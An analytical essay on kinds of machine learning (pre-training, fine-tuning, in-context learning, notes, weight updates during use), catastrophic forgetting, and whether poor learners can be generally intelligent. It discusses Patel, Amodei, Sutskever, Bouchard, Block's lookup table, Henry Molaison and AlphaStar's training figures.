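To know how much instruction and practice a system needs, one must first decide what counts as learning. Suppose a chatbot with frozen weights loses the first few hands of an invented card game but plays well by the end of the conversation. If learning is any change that comes from experience and improves later performance, the chatbot has learned the game. But Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reserves the word for changes to a model's weights, and in that sense the chatbot has learned nothing. S&P Global (2026) likewise prefers to call what happens within a conversation "conditioning on the prompt". The same chatbot can therefore meet or fail a definition of AGI that requires learning, depending on the kind of learning required.

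### How a language model can change

A language model's weights start as random numbers. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network text, and the network gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts each weight w slightly:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L = −log p

Here p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, so L is large when the prediction was bad. The term ∂L/∂w is how fast L rises as w rises, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Each step makes the right token a little more probable.

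Fine-tuning usually applies the same rule to a smaller set of texts the developer has chosen, such as good answers to customers' questions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones.

Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. The model attempts a problem, a grader scores the result, and the algorithm makes the steps of a good attempt more probable. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, explained that the simple version is slow because the model learns nothing until it proposes a solution, which may take thousands of steps. By contrast, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she has made a mistake.

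All of this normally stops before release, but in-context learning continues because the model computes each new token from everything in its input, including earlier examples and corrections. The context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, limits this learning. For several models, it is one or two million tokens. The model loses the improvement when the conversation ends.

Written notes partly get around this. Software stores them in a file or database and puts the relevant ones back into the model's input next time, without changing the weights.

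A model could learn during use by having its weights updated. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical programming assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. By month six, it is no longer the model its developers tested. Goedecke, a software developer, argues that the mechanics are easy, since a company could run new user input through its existing training process, but that making sure the model gets better is hard. Malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could gradually erase its original training. In August 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still treated models that learn this way as a future development.

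| Kind of learning | What changes | How long it lasts | Data needed | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | All the weights | Until later training overwrites it | Trillions of tokens | The developer |
| Fine-tuning | All the weights, or a small added set | Until later training overwrites it | Often hundreds or thousands of examples | The developer or a business customer |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights | Until later training overwrites it | Many scored attempts | The developer, though the model makes the attempts |
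| In-context learning | Only the input and the model's computations on it | Until the text leaves the context window | One example or more, up to the size of the window | Nobody needs to; it happens as the model reads |
| Written notes | A file or database outside the model | Until someone deletes or replaces them | One experience can be enough | The system, the user or the developer |
| Weight updates during use | Some or all of the weights | Until later updates overwrite it | Anything from one document to months of feedback | The system, under rules the developer sets |

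Regular retraining is harder to classify. Suppose a company retrains its chatbot every month on the previous month's conversations. To a customer, the product appears to keep learning. But each version is frozen, and engineers choose the data, run the training and decide whether to release the result. The product counts as a continual learner only if the engineers are part of the system. By that definition, the chess program was also a continual learner, since its engineers could retrain it whenever the federation changed the rules. The definition seems too broad, because people who ask whether a machine can learn usually want to know what it can do without its engineers.

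### Learning efficiency, continual learning and generalisation

Suppose a tester teaches a system ten jobs in turn and tests it on all ten after each set of lessons. Let s(i, j) be its score on job i after the lessons on job j. The same results then give three separate measurements:

- Learning efficiency is how much the lessons on a job raise the score on that job, compared with how many lessons there were.
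- Continual learning requires that s(1, 10) is not much lower than s(1, 1), so the system has kept the first job, and that it can still learn the tenth.
- Generalisation shows up in conditions that the lessons left out. One example is s(10, 9), the score on the tenth job before any lessons on it.

A system can have any one of these without the other two. For example, some robot arms learn very efficiently, because a worker can program them by guiding them through a movement once. But if such an arm stores only one movement, a new demonstration erases the old one, and if it repeats the movement exactly, it will miss a box that somebody has moved ten centimetres.

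A speech recogniser can generalise without learning from little data or continuing to learn after release. It may accurately transcribe new speakers and sentences, but only after training on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio. Once released, it makes the same mistake with a customer's surname every day.

A narrow system can be a useful continual learner. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning on Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The machines generate too much data to store it all and retrain repeatedly, so the models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the older ones, which stayed in production. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each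 configuration. A system that needed a million examples of each new configuration, and was useless on that configuration until it had seen them, would still be a continual learner, because the term puts no limit on how much data a system needs.

People often treat learning efficiency, generalisation and continual learning as the same thing, partly because humans have all three. Sutskever describes two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does really well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks AI models are like the first, but to a greater degree. The second student learned more efficiently, but Sutskever's prediction about her career is a claim about generalisation, since a career consists mostly of things that weren't in the competition.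 The example doesn't address continual learning, because neither student forgets anything.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network trained on a new task can abruptly lose its skill at earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known about it for more than 35 years.

A made-up example shows how new training can undo something a model has learned. The model predicts the price of a café order by adding one number for soup and one for bread. It trains on orders of soup with bread, which cost $10, and ends up with $5 for each. Then it trains only on orders of soup alone, which cost $8. This raises the soup number to $8 but leaves the bread number at $5, because none of the new orders include bread. The model now predicts $13 for soup with bread, when it used to predict the correct $10.

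The model could have stored both facts, because values of $8 for soup and $2 for bread fit every order. Training on a mixture of old and new orders would have found those values. Mixing in old examples, which researchers call replay, is a standard remedy, but it requires keeping the old data.

A larger model can forget less. Suppose all the soup-only orders were takeaway, and the model has a third number for takeaway, starting at zero. Training now splits the missing $3 between two numbers, so soup rises to $6.50 and takeaway to $1.50. The guess for soup with bread in the café rises to $11.50, an increase of $1.50 instead of $3. If the developer freezes the soup and bread numbers and trains only the takeaway number, which is roughly the idea behind LoRA, the old guess stays at $10. But the model then wrongly adds $3 for takeaway, so its guess for soup with bread to take away will be wrong.

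Sources disagree about how serious forgetting is in large language models. *Transformer* reported in January 2026 that it had not become any less inevitable in them, and that some evidence suggested larger models might forget more. Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), argues that scale and pre-training have greatly reduced the problem. Wider networks forget less in vision tasks, partly because the updates for different tasks overlap less, and pre-trained models forget less than models that start from random weights. A network that seems to have forgotten a task often still contains what it needs for it, and retraining only the last layers can restore the skill.

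Lampinen's best evidence is that developers train language models in several stages on very different data, which would fail if each stage wiped out the one before. I find this convincing about training that engineers control, because they choose the mixture of data, limit how far the weights can move and test the result before anyone uses it. A model that updates itself on one customer's emails has none of these protections, so the danger of losing earlier learning could still be serious.

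Continual learners also face loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning later tasks. Lampinen notes that common training methods reduce this too. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a stake in being right because he co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning. A large model that keeps learning without catastrophic forgetting would prove his claim.

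People also use what they remember from old tasks to learn new ones. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster because of them, and may then understand some of the old ones better. Lampinen thinks current language models are weakest at this kind of learning. A model can often learn a new task well within its context, but nobody has a general method for carrying that knowledge into later tasks.

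### How much text a child and a model need

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning efficiency. Llama 3 learned some medicine, law and Portuguese from its trillions of words, and most 13-year-olds know little about these subjects. Models in the BabyLM contest have learned a fair amount of English grammar from 100 million words, though usually by going over the same text many times. A child also sees, touches and tries things, and gets answers to her questions, none of which appears in a word count.

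Evolution may have given her a head start as well. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but he recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having spent most of his time at home. He doubts that evolution also explains how quickly people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for it to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people may have a better learning method. The argument is plausible but not decisive, because evolution could have supplied general abilities that help with programming, such as planning or understanding what a teacher means.

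Llama 3's figure also measures pre-training, which happens once. Teaching a finished model one new job can take only a few pages of data.

### Experiments on learning after training

In 2024 Google tested its Gemini 1.5 Pro model on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The researchers put a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences into the model's context. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. It learned to do this from a modest amount of text, without any change to its weights.

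In 2025 Seth Aycock and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam studied which parts of a grammar book help a model translate. Nearly all the benefit came from the translated example sentences and hardly any from the explanations of grammar. A small translation model fine-tuned on the same kind of sentences did about as well. The language models they used are now old, and newer ones may make better use of explanations. But the result suggests that a model's notes should contain plenty of examples, and that a page of rules may help less than its author expects.

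A model's performance also depends on what it can keep between steps, as GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Some researchers have tried to build memory into the network itself. Google's Titans, first published in December 2024, runs a small memory module beside a frozen main model, and the module changes its own weights in response to surprising input. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, uses some weights that change quickly to absorb new information and others that change slowly to protect existing knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard models on several benchmarks, including tests of forgetting.

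However, HOPE had between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of what leading models have, and the tests didn't show whether it could pick up new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". People still prepared HOPE's data, while a human-level learner, in Liu's view, would have to collect its own data from experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

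NVIDIA's TTT-E2E method updates a model's weights during use by training the model to predict the text it is reading. In a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan presented tests of whether in-context learning can make such updates safer. She hypothesizes that a model that can infer from its context which task it is doing can confine the changes to the weights that matter for that task. In the café example, the model would have to recognize that the new orders don't include bread before working out the price of the soup.

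### Whether context, notes and retraining are enough

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made continual learning a central topic in arguments about AGI. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) reported spending more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. He rated them about five out of ten at simple jobs, such as rewriting transcripts or picking clips. It bothered him more that he couldn't coach them to improve as he would a person. When he co-wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but the improvement did not carry over to the next session.

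He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes instructions for the next. Nobody will play well on the first attempt, however good the instructions become. In August 2026, Patel used the same comparison, but with the students writing the instructions, to argue that AI won't do whole jobs as well as people if it has to rely on text files for memory between sessions.

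Sutskever agreed in November 2025 that continual learning matters. He said a human being is not an AGI by the usual standard, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning instead. He would call a system superintelligent if it were like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Such a system would fail the test in OpenAI's Charter on its first day and might pass some years later. But Sutskever considers poor generalisation the more fundamental fault in today's models, so a frozen model with a perfect memory would satisfy Patel more than it would satisfy him.

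Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks pre-training, reinforcement learning and in-context learning "may just be enough" for AI that can do the work of a country full of geniuses, although he said nobody has built that yet. He described in-context learning as a weaker, shorter-term version of learning on the job, and said a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. He also thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

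Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, considers existing systems to be AGI. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argues that continual learning in Patel's sense doesn't matter for current AI progress. He expects enough scaling to produce systems whose behaviour is indistinguishable from human learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues more cautiously that context and memory can replace weight updates "for most practical purposes".

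Patel and Amodei's most useful disagreement was about programming. Amodei said that lacking a year's experience at the company isn't high on the list of complaints about Anthropic's coding tool. Patel replied that programmers are unusual because their past work is in the codebase, where a model can read it. Amodei took this as support for his view, since the model learns in minutes what takes a new engineer six months. I think they are both right, and that their disagreement is about how much of a job somebody has written down.

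The evidence on productivity doesn't settle the question. Patel cited METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced developers working on code they knew well felt faster with AI tools but were about 20 per cent slower. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, and estimated the total speed-up at 15 to 20 per cent. The trial used tools that are now well out of date, and Amodei's figure is an estimate by the head of a company that sells AI tools.

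### Six months at a roofing firm

Suppose a roofing firm hires a woman who knows the trade to write its quotes. Her first quotes are competent but often wrong for this firm. After six months she knows which supplier delivers late, which customers dispute every bill, and how the owner likes to word bad news. She can also guess from a customer's photos how much rotten wood the crew will find under the tiles.

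A frozen model with no notes would perform the same on its last day as on its first. A long context helps for a while. A job involving 30,000 words of emails, calls and documents a day would use about 40,000 tokens a day, filling a window of one or two million tokens in five to ten weeks. The whole six months would take about five million tokens, not counting photos. Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, though Patel noted that users report worse results when contexts get very long.

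Notes would solve much of this, because most of those words aren't worth keeping. A note such as "This customer disputes every bill" is as useful to a model as to a person. But notes can fail when they leave out a reason. Patel found that his coding tool would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary of the earlier session didn't explain why they had made it. At the roofing firm, a model might go back to a cheap supplier because its notes record the prices but not the flooded kitchen.

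The saxophone comparison is misleading because each of Patel's students is a beginner, whereas a model starts every new session already knowing a great deal about roofs, prices and polite letters. The model is more like a professional musician who reads the band's notes before a concert. The notes won't teach her the saxophone, but they may be all she needs if she already plays it. Patel's argument therefore works best for skills that the model lacks and that nobody can put into words.

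Judging rot from photos may be one. If the firm wins 150 jobs in six months, it will have 150 sets of photos, each paired with what the crew found. The new employee can learn a lot from these. A model could keep them all and look up the most similar cases for each new quote. This might work fairly well, given how much examples improved the Kalamang translations. Retraining on 150 cases is riskier. *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that updating weights on a little new data usually causes either catastrophic forgetting or a very small change.

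A developer could instead collect 150,000 cases from a thousand roofing firms and train one model on all of them. That model might judge rot better than any employee, since nobody sees that many roofs in a lifetime. But as with the bakery's accounts, the model would still need notes on the firm's local habits.

Some companies are also trying to train the local habits into the weights. According to Inc. Russia, a start-up called Trajectory lets businesses retrain openly available models on feedback from their own work. Another company, Engram, wants a model to know a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't include any measure of how well the products learn.

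Cost may also keep a small roofing company from having its own model. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 pieces of text at once, all with the same weights. A bank with thousands of agents could generate that many, but a single user with a private set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing for the same work. Small LoRA-style additions could avoid most of this extra computing, if they can hold what the model needs to learn.

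If context and notes are enough, the system should get steadily better at this firm's quotes, and a good part of the improvement should come from its experience there. To check, the firm would have to compare its system in month six with a fresh copy of the same model that has only the handbook given to new staff. Otherwise it could easily credit the system with learning it didn't do, because the vendor will probably have released a better model in the meantime. In February 2026 Patel rated models at about seven out of ten for picking clips, up from the five he had given such jobs eight months earlier, and his own coaching did not contribute to the improvement.

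## The argument that a poor learner is only narrowly intelligent

Patel doubts that a model which can't learn on the job will do whole jobs as well as a person. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) makes the stronger claim that such a model isn't generally intelligent, however much it can do. Bouchard posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, originally under the title "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence".

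Bouchard's main aim was to show that the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 is well below 1 in 1,000, so much of the post is about whether more data and computing could make up for inefficient learning. The forecast rests on an argument about what general intelligence is. Bouchard doesn't set it out in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. General intelligence is competence across an open and changing range of tasks.
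2. No stock of skills fixed in advance covers that range.
3. Only learning quickly from little new data covers the rest, so a system that learns poorly is narrow, however many skills it has.
4. Present AI systems learn poorly.
5. Therefore, present AI systems are narrow.

In the comments on *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard explained that the argument allows for systems that keep learning after release, although the original title suggests that frozen weights are the problem. Such systems would still learn too little from each new experience, and generalise too poorly, to do most human jobs competently. The argument would therefore apply even to a model that updated its weights every night, unless it also learned a lot from each day.

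### Three claims about learning

Learning quickly could be the same thing as general intelligence, a requirement for it, or just evidence of it. Bouchard moves between the first two claims, writing in one place that general intelligence "means learning fast" and in another that it "is (or at least, requires)" the ability to learn quickly from very little data.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
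| Learning quickly is general intelligence | A fast learner that isn't generally intelligent, or a generally intelligent system that learns slowly |
| General intelligence requires learning quickly | A generally intelligent system that learns slowly |
| Learning quickly is evidence of general intelligence | Finding that slow learners cope with new tasks as well as fast ones |

The argument needs only the claim that learning is a requirement for general intelligence. If learning were just evidence of it, a poor learner might still be generally intelligent for some other reason, and step 3 would show only that this is unlikely.

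The argument also depends heavily on its opening definition. Someone who thinks "general" just means "covering a great many tasks" will reject the words "open and changing", and the rest of the argument gives them no reason to reconsider. Bouchard's definition is reasonable, and close to Wang's and Yudkowsky's, but it already assumes much of the conclusion. It also needs a limit, since no human can become competent at everything. A fair standard would be coping with new tasks about as well as people do.

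### A table of every conversation

Ned Block's imaginary question-answering machine seems to work without any learning. His 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them in a machine. After each remark a judge types, the machine finds a conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. The judge can't tell it from a person, yet all it does is look up replies. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He doesn't require that process to resemble ours, and would call Martians intelligent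 even if their minds worked quite differently from human ones.

Suppose the judge spends the hour teaching the machine an invented card game. The table includes conversations in which a pupil misunderstands a rule, accepts a correction and then plays well, so the machine will appear to learn the game. It will also appear to adjust if the judge changes the rules halfway through. The entries in the table never change, so a fixed set of entries seems to cover an open range of tasks, at least for an hour.

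Bouchard could reply that this machine does learn, because its place in the table depends on everything the judge has typed so far, as with the table for the two-button game. That would remove the counterexample, but by the same standard a language model with frozen weights also learns, because it improves within a conversation as a result of what the user has typed.

Another objection to Block is that the table's designers did the work that required intelligence. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its conversation rather than its inner workings. The machine is like a suitor reciting love poetry that a friend whispers to him, because even if the lines are excellent, they aren't his own replies.

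Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, objects that the table couldn't exist. Ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2⁴⁰⁰, or 10¹²⁰, sensible messages 400 characters long. One generous estimate puts the storage capacity of the visible universe at about 10¹²⁰ bits. A table that fit in the universe could therefore cover only some 70 words of conversation, which is less than a minute of talk. A real machine that keeps up a conversation for an hour must produce its replies in some far more compact way, and Shieber counts that as a mark of intelligence.

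Shieber's reply establishes that a general system needs methods that extend beyond the cases its designers listed, which is generalisation, but not that the system has to go on learning. It seems to support the second step of the argument because no stock of ready-made answers can cover an open range, but a system can store methods instead. A pocket calculator, for example, can add any two eight-digit numbers, about ten quadrillion possible pairs, without storing the sums or ever learning anything.

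Whether a fixed set of methods could be enough is harder to settle. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a companion post by Bouchard, gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that can play 57 Atari video games but couldn't play a 58th. This is true in one sense, but MuZero is a learning method that DeepMind ran separately on each game, producing a separate, narrow network each time. The method is fairly general but inefficient, since it could presumably learn a 58th game too, but only after hundreds of millions of frames of play.

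### A man who could not form new memories

Some people have lost most of their ability to learn but kept their other mental abilities. The best known is Henry Molaison, an American whose surgeon removed part of each side of his brain in 1953, when he was 27, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could hold a normal conversation, but he forgot it soon after it ended. For the rest of his life he formed hardly any lasting memories of facts or events. Yet two years after the operation he scored 112 on an IQ test, where 100 is average, which was slightly higher than his score before it.

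Molaison was close to a real case of the hypothetical engineer with a brain injury. He had lost much of his ability to learn quickly but apparently little of his general intelligence. If he was still generally intelligent, as it seems natural to say, then learning quickly and general intelligence can't be the same thing.

He is a weaker counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires learning, because he hadn't lost all ability to learn. He could still follow a new instruction for as long as he kept it in mind. He once remembered the number 584 for 15 minutes by working out sums that led back to it, then forgot both the number and the sums. The psychologist Brenda Milner also had him trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He got much better over three days, although each day he believed he had never tried it before.

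IQ tests may also have failed to measure what he lost. They mostly consist of short problems, so they seldom require anyone to remember what happened last week. In later life Molaison worked at a workshop for disabled people, attaching cigarette lighters to cardboard displays. He could do the job, but away from the workshop he couldn't say what it was. A bright man of his age would normally have had far more jobs open to him. Someone who thinks of general intelligence as the ability to cope with a changing life could reasonably say that the operation damaged it in a way the tests didn't measure.

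Amnesia doesn't always prevent people from learning facts. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose brains had suffered similar damage in childhood, one of them at birth. They could barely remember what they had done during the day, yet all three attended ordinary schools, learned to read and write, and acquired roughly normal general knowledge. The phrase "can't form new memories" can therefore describe quite different impairments, and a frozen model's impairment need not match any of them.

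Molaison's case shows that someone can reason well about many things with very little lasting learning. It doesn't show that a mind could do so without having learned a great deal earlier, or without being able to use new information for a few minutes. A defender of frozen language models can say that they too learned a great deal earlier, in training, and can use new information in their context. But that makes the models generally intelligent only if they reason about new problems roughly as well as he did, and evidence from amnesiac patients can't show whether the models do.

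### A fast learner who knows nothing

The opposite case is a machine that could master any trade from a week of lessons but has just been switched on. It can't yet drive, cook, read or respond to a heart attack. This machine is already an AGI by Yudkowsky's definition, but it fails Bouchard's first step, which requires competence.

A healthy 18-year-old could learn surgery, but no one choosing a surgeon would call them competent at it yet. Defending the claim that a machine is generally intelligent by counting anything it could learn as part of its competence therefore departs from how people use the word.

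A lack of knowledge also takes time to fix. If the machine needs a week to learn each trade, a thousand trades will take it about 19 years, while the bundle of ten thousand frozen programs can do its thousand trades from the start. The machine will need somebody to teach it, too, because even a perfect learner can't learn to diagnose an illness without cases or books.

The example of the newly switched-on machine shows that learning quickly isn't enough for general competence. Molaison kept a good deal of general competence after becoming a very poor learner of facts. Together, the two cases rule out the claim that general competence and the ability to learn are identical. The machine example doesn't refute the claim that learning is a requirement, because a requirement doesn't have to be sufficient.

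### Whether a large stock would cover most work

One objection is that nobody needs a system that can do everything. If developers give a model enough skills, it may be able to do nearly all the tasks people want done, and the rest may hardly matter.

How much the remainder matters depends on how the tasks combine. Suppose a model's fixed skills cover 95 per cent of the tasks in a job, and a working day consists of 20 tasks. If the unfamiliar tasks are scattered at random, the chance that a whole day contains none of them is

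0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so about two days in three will include something the model can't do. This may be fine if a colleague can take over those tasks. It is a serious problem if the unfamiliar task comes in the middle of a job and everything after it depends on the result. The same model could therefore save a company a lot of money and still be unable to work alone.

Bouchard also doubts that developers could collect enough data, because much of it doesn't exist. Therapists seldom record their sessions, for privacy reasons, which makes it hard to teach even human students. Important negotiations take place in private. A factory may use a machine that appears in few videos or none. These skills are hard to copy from the internet, but that doesn't prove that a model lacks them. A therapist's work draws on language, psychology and experience of people, and a model could acquire some of each from other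 sources. How well it could then do the work depends on how well it generalises.

Bouchard also argues that having a skill normally implies being able to adapt it. When we say that someone can play StarCraft II, a competitive strategy game, we assume that she'll adjust to a strategy nobody has seen before, even if she loses a few games first. A model that fails as soon as the game changes has the skill only in a weaker sense. This seems right about how people talk, and it explains why test scores can give a misleading impression of a machine. But it isn't a reason to define skill that way. If skill includes adapting to change, the claim that no stock of skills is enough without learning becomes impossible to test, because nothing without learning would count as a stock of skills.

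### Whether retraining can replace learning

A developer can retrain a model when the world changes, and the customer may not care that the model didn't do the learning itself. For a job like bookkeeping, this is a strong objection to the argument.

It depends on how quickly things change. If a change lasts L days before the next one, and a system needs R days to catch up, then the share of the time in which the system is up to date is

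1 − R ÷ L

when R is smaller than L, and zero otherwise. With monthly retraining, a model might be 30 days behind. If the tax rules change once a year, it is up to date about 92 per cent of the time. A person who needs three days to learn the new rules manages 99 per cent, which is hardly a decisive advantage. But suppose fraudsters invent a new trick every 30 days. The person is then up to date 90 per cent of the time, and the retrained model never is.

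The formula leaves out how much data the change provides. Three examples of a new fraud may be enough for an experienced investigator but far too few to retrain a model. The formula also leaves out who does the work. If engineers have to notice each change, collect examples and check the results, they are doing part of the job that the model supposedly does alone.

Retraining can therefore substitute for learning when changes are slow, well documented and common to many customers, as they are in a lot of paid work.

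### What people inherit from other people

Individual people may also be less general than they look. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The two men learned from them to eat nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. They ate large amounts of it but apparently hadn't learned the preparation that makes it safe, and they died. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the expedition to argue that human success depends less on individual cleverness than on knowledge that communities build up over generations.

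Burke and Wills were presumably fast learners by any standard we would apply to a machine, but they lacked a stock of skills that had been fixed long before they arrived. If human generality comes largely from such a stock, it seems unfair to call a language model narrow for relying on one, especially when so much of its stock is the written record of human culture.

This objection counts against the idea that a general intelligence works everything out for itself. It does less damage to the claim that general intelligence requires learning, since somebody had to discover how to prepare nardoo and every child had to learn it from an adult. Culture gives people more to learn, but it helps them only because they can already learn from a few demonstrations. A chimpanzee raised in a human home hears plenty of English and never learns to speak it. The Yandruwandha had both the accumulated knowledge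 and the ability to pass it on, and the explorers' mistake shows how much can go wrong when people learn only part of it.

### Few tasks or fixed tasks

The argument that poor learners are "narrow" also uses the word in two senses. Ordinarily, a narrow system is one that can do only a few tasks, such as a chess program. In the argument's conclusion, it is one limited to a fixed set of tasks, which might be enormous. The usual definition of narrow AI allows both meanings because it refers to a "limited or fixed" set of tasks.

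Someone who accepts the argument in the second sense can easily come to accept it in the first. In the comments, Bouchard calls language models "just another narrow AI" and compares them with AlphaGo and AlphaFold. But even if all three have fixed limits, a language model can draft a contract, translate a poem and repair a program, none of which AlphaGo or AlphaFold can do. An employer or a regulator who expected them to have similar effects would be badly mistaken.

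Goertzel's term "closed-scope" avoids the confusion. If the argument works, it shows that a poor learner has a closed scope, but not how wide that scope is. That conclusion is still interesting, though it gives no reason to think a language model is narrow in the way a chess program is.

### AlphaStar's 60,000 years

Bouchard's main evidence that present systems learn poorly is AlphaStar, a program from DeepMind that plays StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating human games and then practised against copies and variants of itself. Bouchard puts the practice at 60,000 years. For comparison, Bouchard imagines a human who turns professional at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth, which is a deliberate overestimate. This makes

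35 × 16 ÷ 24 ≈ 23 years of play

and 60,000 ÷ 23 is about 2,600.

The 60,000 years are hard to reconcile with DeepMind's own account. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe training a league of 12 agents for 44 days, with 16,000 matches running at once for each agent. If the matches ran at normal speed, each agent played for

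16,000 × 44 ÷ 365 ≈ 1,900 years

and all 12 together played for about 23,000. The matches might have run faster than normal, but other figures suggest that they didn't run much faster. The training algorithm for each agent processed about 50,000 steps a second, and a step covered about 0.37 seconds of play on average. Over 44 days, that comes to about 27,000 years for the whole league, which is still less than half of Bouchard's figure.

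Some published figures are much lower. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about an earlier version, gives up to 200 years for each agent. Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, also estimated roughly 200 human years when discussing the later version. His estimate is hard to reconcile with the 1,900 years above, and he may have been recalling the figure for the earlier version.

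The human figure is also uncertain, but in the other direction. Someone who practises ten hours a day for five years has played for about two years in total, not 23. The table shows how much the ratio depends on these choices.

| What counts as AlphaStar's practice | Years of play | Compared with 23 human years | Compared with 2 human years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyals's reported estimate | 200 | 9 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
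| One agent in the final league | about 1,900 | 80 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| All 12 agents | about 23,000 | 1,000 to 1 | 12,000 to 1 |
| Bouchard's figure | 60,000 | 2,600 to 1 | 30,000 to 1 |

It seems wrong to compare the whole league with one person. Each agent updated its weights from its own games, and the others were its practice partners. A professional also has practice partners, and nobody counts their hours as hers. The league is more like the whole community of players, who invent strategies that everyone else has to counter. Vinyals and colleagues mention about 90,000 active ranked players on the European server. If each of them played for 200 hours a year, that community would accumulate about 2,000 years of play every year.

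Comparing one agent with one player gives a ratio between 80 and 1,000. The player still has some unfair advantages. She already knows what an army is and why one might attack from behind, and she can read about a strategy that took other people months to develop. AlphaStar's network started with no such knowledge, though it was trained to imitate 971,000 recorded games. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* estimates that these games amount to 18.5 years of continuous play, and that a person would need a thousandth or a ten-thousandth as much to reach a comparable level. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84 per cent of ranked players, so by this estimate a person could reach that level in 16 to 160 hours, which is optimistic. If she needs 1,000 hours, the ratio is about 160.

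Bouchard's conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form. AlphaStar needed far more experience than a person does, probably by a factor of hundreds, though the exact number is unreliable. But it did not learn slowly. It completed its league training in 44 days, and no human has become a StarCraft II grandmaster in that time. Wherever a developer can run thousands of cheap simulations at once, a system can make up for inefficient learning with more experience and still adapt sooner than a person. This method is of little use in much of the work that Bouchard has in mind, such as therapy, where no one can trust simulated patients to react realistically.

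A few weeks before DeepMind tested the frozen AlphaStar against the public, the game's publisher replaced some of the maps. Rather than retrain the program, DeepMind had it play only on the four maps, out of seven, that it had trained on. Human players could also choose to play on just four, so this was within the rules. But the choice suggests that the researchers did not expect a program better than 99.8 per cent of ranked players to cope equally well with new terrain.

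Bouchard predicts that a professional would lose to AlphaStar over five games but would find its weaknesses and win over a hundred. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. Vinyals and colleagues used anonymous accounts so that opponents wouldn't recognise the program, and they acknowledge that their results don't measure how it would do under repeated play. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who lost 5–0 to the earlier version, won a later game against a different prototype, which had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map as people do.

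### Whether present models learn poorly

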